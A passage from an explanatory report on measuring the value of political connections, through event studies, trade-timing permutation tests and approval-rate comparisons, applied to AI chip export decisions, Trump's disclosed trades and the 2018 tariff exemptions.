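The value of a decision also differs from the value of a connection. Suppose a company's gift to a president's pet project raises the company's chance of getting the $50 billion licence from 50% to 80%. The gift is worth 30% of $50 billion, or $15 billion. If investors understand this, the company's market value rises by $15 billion when they learn of the gift, and by only $10 billion more if the licence is approved. If they never learn of the gift, the market value rises by $25 billion on approval, and the rise would be the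 same whatever the reason for the approval. Testing the connection therefore requires news about the connection itself, such as a friendly official's unexpected appointment or departure.

Close elections provide such news. Akey (2015), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, compared companies that had donated to narrow winners of special elections to Congress, held outside the normal calendar, with companies that had donated to narrow losers. After the elections, abnormal returns were 3% higher for the winners' donors. If investors consider a race an even bet, the winner's donors gain half the value of the connection and the loser's donors lose half, so the gap between them measures the whole value. A 2013 draft of the study reported a gap of 1.7% to 6.8%, over windows of three to seven days. It found no gap in special elections that were not close, as one would expect if investors already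 knew who would win.

### What connections have been worth

The most famous estimate comes from Indonesia under President Suharto. Fisman (2001), in *Estimating the Value of Political Connections*, studied 79 companies in the country's largest business groups, which a Jakarta consultancy had rated from one to five for their dependence on Suharto. Rumours about Suharto's health spread on the stock exchange six times between 1995 and 1997, and each time the share prices of the more dependent companies fell further. In the episode with the steepest losses, a company's shares fell an extra 0.95 percentage points for each point on the scale, or 3.8 percentage points between the bottom and the top.

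These rumours only raised the chance that Suharto would leave office. To estimate the full value of a connection, Fisman asked investment bankers how far the market would fall if Suharto died suddenly. The most common answer was 20%, and extending the pattern to a fall of that size gave a gap of about 23 points between the most and least dependent companies. Fisman warns that this estimate is "quite far out of sample", and it is about six times the largest gap in the data. The evidence for the direction of the effect is stronger. Dependent companies did no worse than others in the week after Indonesia floated its currency in August 1997, so they were not simply more sensitive to bad news.

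Estimates for the United States are mostly smaller. In May 2001 Senator Jim Jeffords left the Republican Party, which unexpectedly gave the Democrats control of the Senate. In *The Jeffords Effect*, Jayachandran (2004) found that 498 of the largest listed companies lost 0.8% of their value that week for every $250,000 they had given to the Republican Party in the previous election cycle. Donors to the Democrats gained about half as much per dollar, but this estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Jayachandran also checked that week's news and business pages in two national newspapers for other causes. The main alternative explanation was a rebound in technology shares, but excluding technology companies hardly changed the result.

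A much larger effect appeared during the financial crisis. On the afternoon of Friday 21 November 2008, news leaked that Barack Obama would nominate Timothy Geithner, head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, as Treasury Secretary. In *The value of connections in turbulent times*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2016) identified the financial companies whose executives had met Geithner officially or sat on boards with him. They report that these companies had abnormal returns of about 6% after the first full day of trading and about 12% after ten days. When tax problems threatened the nomination in January 2009, the connected companies' shares fell.

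The market was rebounding at the time, and connected companies rose with it. In one comparison, from the leak to 8 December, companies that had met Geithner beat the others by 37 percentage points in raw returns, but adjusting for market movements with the market model cut the gap to 16. The gains could also reflect the government's bailout of Citigroup, the bank with the most ties to Geithner, on the Sunday between the leak and the official announcement. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore dropped Citigroup and the 10% of companies whose shares had moved most closely with it. The result held, but only 15 companies with recorded meetings remained in the sample. They also found no similar gain for companies tied to the other recent Treasury Secretaries, and cite a study that estimated the value of ties to Vice President Dick Cheney as zero. The crisis gave the Treasury unusual freedom to decide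 which companies to rescue, which probably made the connection to Geithner valuable.

Studies of the 2024 presidential election also find sizeable effects. Koch and Schiereck (2025), in *How CEO donations drive stock prices*, report that five days after the election, companies whose chief executives leaned Republican in their donations had abnormal returns 3.5 percentage points higher than those whose chief executives leaned Democratic. Aktuğ and Torul (2026), in *Political Capital*, accounted for anticipation by using the odds on Polymarket, an online exchange where people bet on events. They grouped 71 companies by the party that received most of their donations. Each additional percentage point in Donald Trump's chance of winning opened a gap of up to 0.25% between the Republican and Democratic groups.

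The attempt to assassinate Trump on 13 July 2024 provides a check, since no company's results could have caused it. Trump's odds rose by 7.5 points, which at 0.25% a point implies a gap of about 1.9%. The gap on the next trading day was 1.2%. The election result is a rougher check. Polymarket gave Trump about a 70% chance the day before, so at the same rate the remaining 30 points should have been worth 7.5%, roughly twice what Koch and Schiereck measured. The two studies may not conflict, because they define ties differently and the 0.25% takes about 20 trading days to build up. But an auditor who used the 0.25% to value one company's donations could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

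Event studies can also use meetings. Brown and Huang (2020), in *All the president's friends*, matched White House visitor logs from 2009 to 2015 with the names of corporate executives and found positive abnormal returns around meetings with key policymakers. In a Cato Institute summary of an earlier version, they reported a gain of 0.865% over 51 days, from ten days before a meeting to 40 days after. Cancelled visits produced no significant gain, which counts against the idea that executives visit when their companies are already doing well. A stock with a daily variation of 2% varies by about 14% over 51 days of ordinary trading, so a gain of 0.865% could not be detected from a single visit. Averaging over 2,286 meetings reduces the uncertainty to roughly 0.3%, assuming the meetings were independent.

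A friend's promotion can also make a company less valuable. *Power, Scrutiny, and Congressmen's Favoritism for Friends' Firms* (Do, Lee and colleagues, 2023) looked at companies with a director who had been at university with a candidate for Congress. A week after close elections, companies connected to the winners had lost 1.3% and companies connected to the losers had gained 1.9%, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. Most of the effect came from candidates who already held power in state politics. By winning, they moved to an office with more power but also more scrutiny.

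Do and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Fowler and co-authors, which they consider the most thorough on campaign contributions. It found an average effect very close to zero, which is hard to reconcile with Akey's 3%. Studies of Citizens United, the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that loosened limits on political spending, are just as divided. According to the survey by Akey and colleagues, one study found that politically active companies lost value after the ruling, another found that they gained, and a third found no significant reaction. The survey still concludes that connections are generally valuable, which seems fair for the evidence as a whole, but the evidence for donations alone is weaker.

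### Why a valuable connection may be proper

An abnormal return measures what investors think a tie is worth. It does not show how the company benefits, or whether it benefits at all. If investors believe that donors get licences, a donor's shares may rise on news of the gift even if officials ignore it.

Much of the measured value may come from shared preferences, since companies that give to Republicans may expect to do better under Republican policies whether or not they donate. Jayachandran's results fit this account quite well. Most of the relation between donations and abnormal returns came from differences between industries, with no clear relation within industries. If Republicans had been rewarding individual donors, a company that gave heavily should have lost more than a competitor that gave nothing. The change in market value in dollars did suggest such a difference, but the estimate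 was imprecise. Jayachandran leaves open whether donations change what politicians do.

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that their result is not evidence of corruption. Geithner had never run for office, so he had no campaign donors to repay, and he had already had plenty of chances to take a lucrative private job. They think it more likely that in an emergency an official takes calls from people he knows and hires people he trusts. That may be unfair to companies whose executives he does not know, and it could still be undue influence. But share prices cannot show whether the callers influenced him through friendship or through good advice.

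Brown and Huang also looked at what happened after the meetings. Companies whose executives had visited won more government contracts than similar companies and had more favourable regulatory news. Both results are compatible with the information channel, since an executive who explains a product well may deserve the contract. By the estimate in the Cato summary, profits from the extra contracts account for only about 11% of the rise in the share price.

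The strongest evidence of favouritism in this group comes from Do and colleagues, because they tested whether scrutiny changed the value of a tie. They used the spread of Craigslist, a classified advertising website that took revenue from local newspapers and so weakened their reporting. In places that Craigslist had entered, companies lost more when their friend left state politics for Congress. Weaker reporting should make favours more valuable, but not useful information. The inference is still indirect because nobody observed a favour, but this kind of result can distinguish between the two.

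### The largest AI companies

Event studies work badly for the companies with the most at stake in AI policy. Suppose a company is worth $4 trillion, as the largest AI firms have been, and its daily returns have a standard deviation of 2%, close to the 1.94% in Aktuğ and Torul's sample. The smallest significant one-day move is then 3.9%, or roughly $157 billion, and a true effect of that size would reach significance only about half the time. A decision worth $50 billion would move the price by 1.25% if it completely surprised investors, and by 0.25% if they had thought it 80% likely. An auditor would need about ten similar decisions to detect an average effect of 1.25%, and about 250 to detect one of 0.25%. An insignificant result for such a company is therefore no evidence that a decision or connection was worthless.

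Another problem is that AI companies move the market they are measured against. Suppose looser export rules add 3% to every AI-related stock, and these stocks make up 30% of the index. The index then rises 0.9%. For a stock with a b of 1.5, the market model attributes 1.35% of the rise to the market and leaves an abnormal return of 1.65%, little more than half the true effect. Aktuğ and Torul suspect that something similar shrank their result after the assassination attempt. Using an index of companies with little exposure to AI reduces the error, but it also removes less of the ordinary movement that technology stocks share.

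Decisions about AI also tend to come at the same time as other news. The H200 announcement included both Nvidia's permission to sell and the government's 25% share of the revenue. Investors reacted to the two together, so no choice of event window can separate their effects. The trade truce could also have raised the share price by itself.

Some of the most important companies have no share price to study. OpenAI and Anthropic have been private for most or all of their existence. Investors value a private company mainly when it raises money. These valuations come months apart, so each reflects everything that happened since the last.

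### Smaller companies, rivals and shorter windows

An auditor can look instead at smaller listed companies for which the same decision matters more. Suppose an export approval adds $400 million, or 8%, to the value of a $5 billion supplier of server parts. That gain is detectable even if the supplier's normal daily variation is 3%, since the threshold would be 5.9%. The auditor should choose suppliers by their reported sales to the larger company, before looking at their share prices. A jump in their shares shows that the decision was valuable and that investors had not fully expected it, but not that the larger company's connections produced the decision.

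To measure what a connection is worth, the auditor needs an event that changes the connection and enough companies to average out the noise in their stock prices. One design would compare the stock returns of small AI companies that hired people close to an official with those of similar companies that did not, on the day the official unexpectedly resigns. The results may not apply to the largest AI companies. Do and colleagues found that the loss from a friend's election disappeared for companies worth around $6.4 billion and became a gain for the largest.

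Rivals' share prices help show whether a decision benefits one company or the whole industry. A rule that lets every chipmaker sell more abroad should raise the share prices of several chipmakers, while a permission that helps one company at its competitors' expense should lower the competitors' share prices. A fall in rivals' share prices is a reason to look more closely at how officials chose the winner, but it doesn't prove favouritism, because those prices can also fall when officials choose the best product.

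Prices within the day reduce the noise further. If variation is spread evenly over a trading day of six and a half hours, these are the smallest significant moves for the $4 trillion company:

| Window | Smallest significant move | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Five days | 8.8% | $351 billion |
| One day | 3.9% | $157 billion |
| One hour | 1.5% | $62 billion |
| Five minutes | 0.44% | $18 billion |

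The five-minute window would detect a $50 billion gain if the decision were a complete surprise and investors grasped its value at once. If they had already thought the decision 80% likely, the remaining gain would be $10 billion, which is too small to detect in that window. Investors may also need longer than five minutes to react. In Aktuğ and Torul's data, the gap between the two groups of companies became significant only 50 to 100 minutes after a change in the odds. In the study of Geithner's nomination, connected companies showed no significant abnormal gain in the hour between the leak and the close of trading. For a complicated decision, an hour is probably better than five minutes, with the whole day as a check.

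With short windows, the auditor also needs to know exactly when the news became public. It may have first appeared in a social media post or a reporter's story hours before the official notice. If the shares moved before the earliest public report, the auditor may have missed a leak, or someone may have traded on the decision in advance, which requires a separate test.

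## Testing whether the timing is suspicious

People who learn of a decision before the public does may trade on it, and those who do will tend to buy just before good news. Timing analysis compares how often this happens with how often it would happen by chance. Its best-known success came when researchers examined the dates on which companies granted executives stock options.

### The dates of executives' stock options

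A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the company grants it, so a lower price that day makes the option worth more. *On the timing of CEO stock option awards* (Lie, 2004) examined 5,977 grants to chief executives from 1992 to 2002. Around the 1,668 grants that clearly did not follow a yearly schedule, the shares fell by an abnormal 3% in the 30 trading days before the grant and rose by almost 4% in the 30 days after. Around scheduled grants, where executives had less say over the date, the shares moved only about 1% each way.

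Executives might have timed the grants honestly or half-honestly, for example by asking for options when they knew that good results were coming. But the part of the return explained by the wider market also dipped before the grants and recovered afterwards. Chief executives are unlikely to know what the whole market will do next week, even if they know their own company's next results. Lie inferred that some companies had chosen the date afterwards, looking back for a day when the price was low. He warned that the method might be useless for identifying which companies had done so.

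A change in the reporting rules provided a better test. Until August 2002, companies could report a grant months later, which left plenty of time to choose its date with hindsight. From then on, executives had to report grants within two business days. Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, compared grants before and after the change. The stock price's fall in the week before a grant was about six times as large under the old rule as under the new one, and its rise in the week after was about five times as large. Under the new rule, the pattern disappeared among grants that executives reported within one day and was strongest among the roughly one in five that missed the deadline. Investor scandals at the time may have made executives more cautious, but that would not explain why the pattern survived only where reports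 came late.

Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, then estimated how common the practice was. Without manipulation, a stock should do better in the 20 days after a grant than in the 20 days before it about half the time. Suppose companies manipulate a fraction p of grants, and the stock always does better after those. The stock then does worse after half of the remaining grants, so the share of all grants followed by worse performance is q = 0.5 × (1 − p), which means p = 1 − 2q. In 39,888 grants, the stock did worse about 43% of the time, which gives a p of 13.6% using the unrounded q. To check the assumption of an even split, Heron and Lie replaced each grant date with a random date three to six months away, and the stock did better after the random date 48% of the time. For grants reported within a day, the formula gave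 only 0.3%, so other explanations, such as companies granting options after a fall in the price, probably contributed little.

A simpler count supports the same conclusion. A month has about 21 trading days, so by chance roughly 5% of grants would fall on the day with the month's lowest price. Harvard Magazine's *Insider Luck* (2007) summarises a study of these "lucky" grants. The share of chief executives' grants that were lucky fell from 15% before the new reporting rule to 8% after it. The researchers attributed about 1,150 grants to opportunistic timing.

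In July 2006 the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, said that over 80 companies were under investigation for backdating stock options. By March 2007, according to Heron and Lie, 257 companies had announced internal reviews or come under federal investigation. The former chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealth settled for $468 million (SEC, *Former UnitedHealth Group CEO/Chairman Settles Stock Options Backdating Case for $468 Million*, 2007). The SEC's *Spotlight on Stock Options Backdating* also lists a two-year prison sentence for a former president of Monster Worldwide and a case against four Broadcom officers that the SEC abandoned after a judge's rulings.

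Heron and Lie estimated that 29.2% of their 7,774 companies, or about 2,270, had manipulated a grant at some point. That was roughly nine times the number known to be under review in 2007. The statistics could show that the practice was widespread, but a case against a particular company needed evidence of what people there had done. In its 2003 complaint against the software company Peregrine, for example, the SEC alleged that an administrator looked back over the days between board meetings and picked the one with the lowest share price.

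### How a permutation test works

Heron and Lie's use of random dates is a simple permutation test, which moves the dates and counts the matches again to estimate how many would occur by chance. The steps for trades and official decisions are as follows.

1. List the decisions from an official source before looking at any trades. For each one, record the day on which the public first had reason to expect it.
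2. Define a match, such as a purchase of a company's shares in the five trading days before a decision that favours it. Settle the minimum size, and how to treat sales, at the same time.
3. Count the matches.
4. Move all the trades by the same random number of trading days, with any that run past the end of the period going back to the start, and count again. Moving them together preserves any clusters. Repeat this many times.
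5. Work out how often the moved dates produce at least as many matches as the real ones. If 300 of 10,000 repetitions do, chance alone would give such a count about 3% of the time.

The result depends heavily on how often the account trades. Suppose an account buys a stock on 6 of the 61 trading days in a quarter. The chance that all six purchases miss the five days before a given announcement is (55 × 54 × 53 × 52 × 51) ÷ (61 × 60 × 59 × 58 × 57), or about 58%, so the chance of at least one match is 42%. Over ten independent decisions, the chance of no match is 0.58¹⁰, which is under 0.5%.

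| Days in the quarter on which the account bought | Chance of a match with one decision | Chance of at least one match over ten independent decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 57% |
| 6 | 42% | 99.5% |
| 12 | 68% | over 99.9% |

If an account buys on six days a quarter, chance alone would put a purchase shortly before about four of ten favourable decisions. A single match is therefore almost no evidence of influence. The number of matches can be informative, though, because chance would produce eight or more in ten only 1.6% of the time.

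The test can mislead if trades and decisions follow the same calendar. Fund managers often rebalance in January, when officials may also finish rules they held over the holidays. Moving the dates at random breaks that link and makes an ordinary coincidence look rare. One remedy is to count how often the other stocks the account bought on the same days also had good news from the government within a week.

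A short record also limits the test. If the auditor moves a quarter's trades together, there are only 61 possible positions, so even with a perfect set of matches the p-value (the share of arrangements that match at least as well) cannot fall below one in 61, or about 1.6%. The test is no use for a single payment followed by a single decision, such as the Emirati investment in a Trump family company before the chip deals with the United Arab Emirates.

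### What studies of politicians' trades have found

Members of Congress hear about bills, contracts and investigations before the public does, and many of them own shares. Researchers have mostly tested whether the stocks members buy later beat the market, which does not require a list of policy decisions to compare with the trades. *Abnormal Returns from the Common Stock Investments of the U.S. Senate* (Ziobrowski, Cheng and colleagues, 2004) found that the stocks senators bought between 1993 and 1998 beat the market by about 0.85 percentage points a month, which would be a remarkable record for a professional fund manager.

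Later studies mostly did not find the same skill. *Capitol Losses* (Eggers and Hainmueller, 2013) found that the portfolios of members of both chambers lagged the market by 2% to 3% a year from 2004 to 2008. This does not refute the earlier result, because the two studies cover different years and a politician who sometimes trades on a tip may still hold a poor portfolio overall. In 2012 the STOCK Act confirmed that insider trading law applies to members of Congress and required them to report trades within 45 days. *Do senators and house members beat the stock market?* (Belmont, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2022) found that the stocks senators bought after the Act did slightly worse than similar stocks.

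Wei and Zhou (2025), in *Captain Gains on Capitol Hill*, compared the stock returns of members of Congress who became party leaders with those of similar members who did not. The two groups did equally well beforehand, but after their promotion the leaders did better by 47 percentage points a year. They also tended to sell stocks ahead of regulatory action and to buy stocks in companies that later won more government contracts. Because the gap is so large and the group of leaders so small, a few very successful investments could account for much of it. But comparing the same people before and after they gained power is a good design, and it points to an advantage that an average over all 535 members would hide.

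We can learn little from this about any single trade. Kadoa's *Who in Washington owns and trades Nvidia stock* counts 192 Nvidia trades by 37 members of Congress between January 2025 and late October 2026, about two a week. For any government decision about Nvidia, a reporter can probably find a member who traded its shares a few days earlier.

### President Trump's trades in early 2026

In May 2026, federal ethics officials released a report of trades in President Trump's name from January to March. Roytburg (2026), in *How Trump’s ‘unusual’ brokerage account traded around his own market-moving decisions*, counted 3,642 trades, about 60 per trading day, worth between $220 million and $750 million in total. The total is imprecise because the law requires only a range for each trade. The report gives dates but not times of day or prices.

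Two of the trades seemed to anticipate a decision on AI chips. On 6 January the accounts bought $500,001 to $1 million of Nvidia stock and $50,001 to $100,000 of stock in AMD, a rival chipmaker. On 13 January the Commerce Department formally approved sales of both companies' chips to China. NOTUS's *Trump Bought Corporations’ Stock as His Administration Boosted Their Business* (2026) reported the sequence. The Trump Organization, the family's company, replied to NOTUS that outside financial institutions had "sole and exclusive authority over all investment decisions", that automated processes carried out the trades, and that neither the president nor his family received notice of them.

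The approval was expected by then. Trump had announced on 8 December that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China and that the same approach would apply to AMD, so anyone who read the news could have bought the shares for that reason on 6 January. Officials may have known the exact date and conditions in advance, but most of the information that could move the price was already public.

The trades around 8 December are therefore a better test. *Trump's accounts made 103 Nvidia trades worth up to $97.5M* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the accounts sold up to $1 million of Nvidia stock four days before the announcement and bought more the day after. Someone who knew about the announcement in advance would have done the opposite. The accounts' largest known Nvidia purchase, of $5 million to $25 million, came in August 2025, a week after Trump publicly confirmed an earlier deal on chip sales to China.

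The base rate also weakens the January coincidence. The published reports date four Nvidia purchases in the first quarter, on 6 and 23 January and 10 and 19 February. *3,700 Trades, Half a Billion USD* (Rasheed, 2026) puts the quarter's Nvidia purchases at $1.8 million to $6.6 million, more than those four add up to, so there must have been at least one more. If purchases fell on five random trading days in the quarter, the chance of at least one in the five trading days before 13 January is 36%. The 6 January purchase fell on the fifth day before, so a four-day window would have missed it. AMD is not a second coincidence, because its purchases and approvals came on the same days as Nvidia's.

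The other trades on those days look like a manager rearranging a portfolio. The U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Executive Branch Personnel Public Financial Disclosure Report* (2026) shows that on 6 January the accounts also bought Microsoft, the tobacco company Philip Morris and the manufacturer Illinois Tool Works, all in the same dollar range as Nvidia. On 10 February, Nvidia was one of 15 companies in which they bought $1 million to $5 million of stock. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's 3,711 Trades Point to Multiple Stock-Market Strategies* (2026) found signs of several overlapping strategies, many of them based on stock indexes and probably automated. EconoTimes' *Trump Investment Accounts Logged 103 Nvidia Trades Through August* (2026) lists both a purchase and a sale of Nvidia on 10 February, which is easier to explain if several managers were working separately.

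Index tracking does not explain every purchase. Philip Morris makes up a far smaller part of any broad index than Nvidia does, so a fund copying an index would not buy similar amounts of both. On 2 February the accounts bought $1 million to $5 million of Kura Sushi, a restaurant chain. Roytburg notes that about $14 million of its shares trade on a typical day. The filing labels that purchase as made at the broker's discretion, which fits the claim that outsiders chose the investments but not the claim that they merely followed an index.

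The Nvidia purchase on 6 January has a different label, "unsolicited", which means that the broker did not recommend it. An order that an outside adviser sent through the broker would get the same label, so the label does not contradict the Trump Organization's account. But the broker should have a record of who placed the order, and an investigator with the power to demand documents should ask for it. Trump's side has also described the arrangement in different ways. The White House told Roytburg that the assets were in a trust "managed by his children", while Trump's son Eric called it a blind trust invested in market indexes.

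A timing test can detect trading on inside information, but it cannot show whether owning a stock affected Trump's decisions. Even proof that he knew nothing about the trades would not remove his conflict of interest. Stanciuc reports that the accounts held $12.5 million to $58 million of Nvidia stock at the end of 2025. A decision that raises the share price by 2% adds between $250,000 and $1.16 million to their value, whether or not anyone trades. *Trump Discloses Hundreds of Stock Trades, Including Nvidia, SpaceX* (Mollman, 2026) quotes Richard Painter, the chief White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, as saying that outside managers may ease worries about inside information but do nothing about conflicts of interest. Presidents are exempt from the main criminal law on such conflicts.

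### Which trades would be harder to explain

Unusual size would be more informative than timing alone. If the accounts normally bought $50,000 of AMD at a time, a $5 million purchase just before an approval would stand out. The filing instead shows a larger purchase after the approval. On 10 February, four weeks after the approval, the accounts bought $500,001 to $1 million of AMD, about ten times as much as on 6 January. The quarter's largest Nvidia purchase was also on 10 February.

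A trade that departs from an account's usual pattern can also be a warning sign, as when a manager who buys the same 40 stocks every month, in steady proportions, once buys a chipmaker alone. Options are another, particularly those that expire within days. A buyer of shares who is wrong about the date of an announcement can wait, but an option that expires too early may become worthless. People therefore have more reason to buy short-dated options when they know when the news will come than when they are acting on a hunch.

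The date of the first public hint of the decision matters most. A purchase made before any newspaper, official or company had mentioned the decision is much harder to explain than one made after weeks of speculation, so the auditor has to search for leaks and rumours, as in an event study.

The auditor must also count the trades that went against the policy news, because leaving them out will make almost anyone who trades often look well informed. On 10 February Trump's accounts sold $5 million to $25 million each of Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Roytburg notes that the administration had leaked a plan the previous morning to spare several large technology companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, from tariffs on chips. The accounts also sold far more Palantir stock than they bought in the first quarter, although the data company signed a billion-dollar agreement with the Department of Homeland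 Security in February. Articles about suspicious trades seldom say much about cases like these.

A fixed list of events protects against a similar mistake. NOTUS paired the 10 February purchase of Nvidia stock with a deal with Meta that Nvidia announced a week later, but that deal was not a government decision. It also noted a purchase the same day of stock in Axon, which makes Tasers, and a government plan to buy Tasers that came to light on 24 February, nine trading days later. Stanciuc mentions an Nvidia sale on 18 May, five days after the secretary of state reportedly briefed Trump on intelligence about the company's chief executive. Trump denied having heard the intelligence, and the accounts bought smaller amounts of Nvidia in the days before and after the sale. Each pairing is worth asking about, but someone free to match trades with company deals, purchasing plans and private briefings,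 over any number of days, will always find some matches.

### Trades minutes before an announcement

Some trades in 2025 and 2026 came so close to a presidential announcement that ordinary portfolio management is a less likely explanation. *Lucrative bets that anticipated Trump's policy surprises warrant scrutiny, experts say* (Reuters, 2026) lists four prominent cases. *Trades ahead of Trump's policy moves raise questions* (Free Malaysia Today) reprints that list and gives the details.

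| Date | The trades | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | Traders exchanged 5,105 options on a rise in the S&P 500 share index at about 1 pm, for $2.14 million | At 1.18 pm Trump paused his tariffs, and the options rose to about $21.4 million |
| 3 January 2026 | One account on the betting site Polymarket had staked about $34,000 on the fall of Venezuela's president | US forces captured him, and the account made about $410,000 |
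| 28 February 2026 | Six Polymarket accounts received money and placed bets in the hours before the strikes on Iran | They made $1.2 million between them |
| 23 March 2026 | Traders exchanged 5,100 oil futures contracts in one minute, mostly selling | Fifteen minutes later Trump delayed an attack on Iran, and Brent crude fell from $112 to $99 a barrel |

Each oil contract covers 1,000 barrels, so someone who had sold all 5,100 contracts before the price fell $13 a barrel would have gained about $66 million. The short interval is a stronger reason for suspicion than the large sums.

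The BBC took some of Trump's most important market-moving statements and checked trading volumes before each. Mediaite's *BBC Report Finds Signs of ‘Insider Trading’ Based on Trump’s Posts* quotes the BBC's conclusion that there was "a consistent pattern of spikes" hours or minutes beforehand. Capitol Trades, a website that tracks politicians' investments, describes the most dramatic of the BBC's five main examples. On 9 March 2026, traders began to bet heavily on a fall in oil prices 47 minutes before a journalist posted that Trump had called the war with Iran almost complete. Trump had said it in an interview with CBS News, so people outside the government could also have known before the post.

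Experts disagree about how much to infer from the trades. Andrew Verstein, who studies insider trading at UCLA, told Reuters that they looked "deeply suspicious", although the examples were few. Aitan Goelman, a former head of enforcement at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, said that such trading would normally draw scrutiny. But Reuters notes that some traders may have been lucky or may have read the signs better than others, because Wall Street firms now hire former military and security advisers. Some trades may also have been hedges, or bets to offset a risk the trader already had. A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, said that ethics rules bar federal employees from profiting from nonpublic information, and that suggesting without evidence that officials had done so was "baseless and irresponsible".

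Choosing between these views requires knowing how often such spikes occur when no announcement follows. Suppose there had been 40 major announcements, and that a spike of the relevant size appeared at random once every two hours of trading. Any given announcement would have about a 12% chance of a spike in the 15 minutes before it, so about five of the 40 would have one by luck. If such a spike appeared only once in a trading week of 32.5 hours, there would be at least one match by luck about a quarter of the time, but almost never four or more. Reuters chose its four cases because they stood out, so they cannot be used to estimate how often spikes occur by chance. The BBC's method of starting from the announcements is better, provided that it also counts those with no spike before them.

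An auditor could run this test on AI policy by comparing the volume of short-dated Nvidia options traded in the hour before each chip export announcement with the volume in the same hour on other days. Exchanges record the time and price of every trade, but the auditor's data would not include the traders' names, which only brokers, exchanges and regulators can connect to the trades. According to S&P Global's *US CFTC chair vows enforcement amid oil futures trading scrutiny* (2026), media reports in April 2026 said that the CFTC had opened an investigation into oil trades made just before Trump's announcements about Iran, including $950 million of trades before news of a ceasefire on 7 April. The agency's chair, Michael Selig, promised lawmakers that it would pursue insider trading.

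## Comparing who gets favourable decisions

When officials decide thousands of similar applications, an auditor can compare approval rates for connected firms and other applicants. The best model for this is Fotak and colleagues' study of exemptions from the 2018 tariffs on Chinese goods.

### How the tariff study works

The Office of the US Trade Representative alone decided the applications, and companies had to file a separate application for each product. Fotak and colleagues matched the applicants by hand to companies with publicly traded shares, which have to publish their accounts. That left 7,015 applications, of which officials approved 1,022 and refused 5,993. This excluded private companies, so the results may not hold for them.

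The study measures political spending in the 2016 election cycle, before the tariffs, so the tariffs could have prompted that spending only if firms expected them. Share prices suggest that few did, since the most exposed companies lost about 1% of their value around several of the tariff announcements. The study also counts ties through lobbyists who later joined the Trump administration, and the tariffs could have prompted those ties even if firms had not expected them.

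The contributions came from political action committees, which companies run but managers and other employees fund. Gifts to super PACs are missing because their donors are hard to trace. Fotak and colleagues divided contributions and lobbying by each company's assets so that a company would not look more connected just because it was larger.

They then used a probit model, a standard tool for yes-or-no outcomes. The model scores each application by adding up facts about the firm and the product, using the weights that best fit the actual decisions, and converts the score into a probability of approval. The weight on contributions to Republicans measures how much those contributions mattered among firms of similar size, profitability and industry that applied in the same round for the same broad type of product. The effect of a change in the score on the probability depends on the starting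 score. Raising the score from −1 to −0.8 lifts the chance of approval from 16% to 21%, but raising it from −3 to −2.8 lifts the chance only from 0.1% to 0.3%.

### What it found

The table shows how much a one-standard-deviation increase in each kind of spending changed the chance of approval, which averaged 14.6%. The dollar amounts are for a company with $7.3 billion in assets, which is typical of the sample.

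| Spending in the 2016 cycle | One standard deviation | Change in the chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions to Republicans | About $44,000 | +3.94 percentage points |
| Contributions to Democrats | About $13,000 | −3.40 percentage points |
| Lobbying | About $75,000 | +2.15 percentage points |

These figures are easy to misquote. Public Citizen reports that chief executives who donated to Republicans had a one in five chance of an exemption, against one in ten for those who supported Democrats. Adding 3.94 points to 14.6% gives roughly the first figure, and subtracting 3.40 points gives roughly the second. But these odds apply to companies whose committees gave one standard deviation more than average, not to all donors.

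An application was 3.3 percentage points less likely to succeed if the firm could buy a substitute outside China, which was one of the programme's official criteria. A standard deviation of contributions mattered about as much. Fotak and colleagues estimate that political spending added 94 approvals, net of the firms that lost an exemption because of their contributions.

The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. A simpler, linear version of the model in the appendix implies changes of about +8.5 points for Republican contributions and −6.4 for Democratic ones, roughly double the main estimates. The estimate for one control variable also looks wrong. Fotak and colleagues estimate that products on China's list of strategic industries were 67.3 points less likely to win approval, and explain that officials virtually never approved them. But their own averages imply that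 officials approved about 23% of applications for listed products and 9% of the rest. The results for contributions do not depend on this variable, since they also appear in a version of the model without it.

### Why a penalty for Democratic donors matters

The penalty for giving to Democrats matters because the rival explanations disagree about it.

| Explanation | Giving to Republicans | Giving to Democrats |
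|---|---|---|
| Information channel | No effect, or some help through better access | No effect, or some help through better access |
| Politically active firms are larger or better run | Helps | Helps |
| Officials reward supporters and punish opponents | Helps | Hurts |
| Officials trust firms on their own side, with no exchange | Helps | Hurts |

If contributions only bought firms a chance to explain the facts, giving to the opposition might not help a firm, but it should not hurt it. The penalty for doing so is therefore strong evidence against the first two explanations. It does not distinguish between the last two, although a firm that loses an exemption because officials distrust its politics still loses it for a reason unrelated to the merits.

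The penalty for Democratic contributions is hard to measure because 76% of the applications from contributing firms came from firms that gave to both parties. When Fotak and colleagues left Republican contributions out of the model and kept the official criteria, the estimated penalty fell by more than half and was no longer significant. This drop is expected if most Democratic donors also gave to Republicans, because the reward for Republican contributions would then hide the penalty. The result therefore depends on the model separating two kinds of giving that usually go together. A better test uses only the 1,217 applications from firms that gave at least two-thirds of their contributions to one party. In that test, both the reward and the penalty were larger.

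### The checks and what they leave open

Fotak and colleagues repeated the analysis to deal with other explanations.

| Check | Explanation it addresses | Contributions | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare only firms based in the same state | Officials protect Republican states | Both effects hold | Not significant |
| Leave out the industries that give most to Republicans | Officials protect friendly industries | Both effects hold | Not significant |
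| Account for the number of employees | Officials protect jobs | Both effects hold | Not significant |
| Account for exposure to political risk | Vulnerable firms give more and have better cases | Both effects hold | Not significant |
| Compare applications with the same product code but different outcomes | Donors import different products | Penalty holds; reward is weaker | Weak |

The lobbying result is therefore much less robust than the contribution results. It disappears when firms are compared only with others in the same state, as they are in all but the last of these checks.

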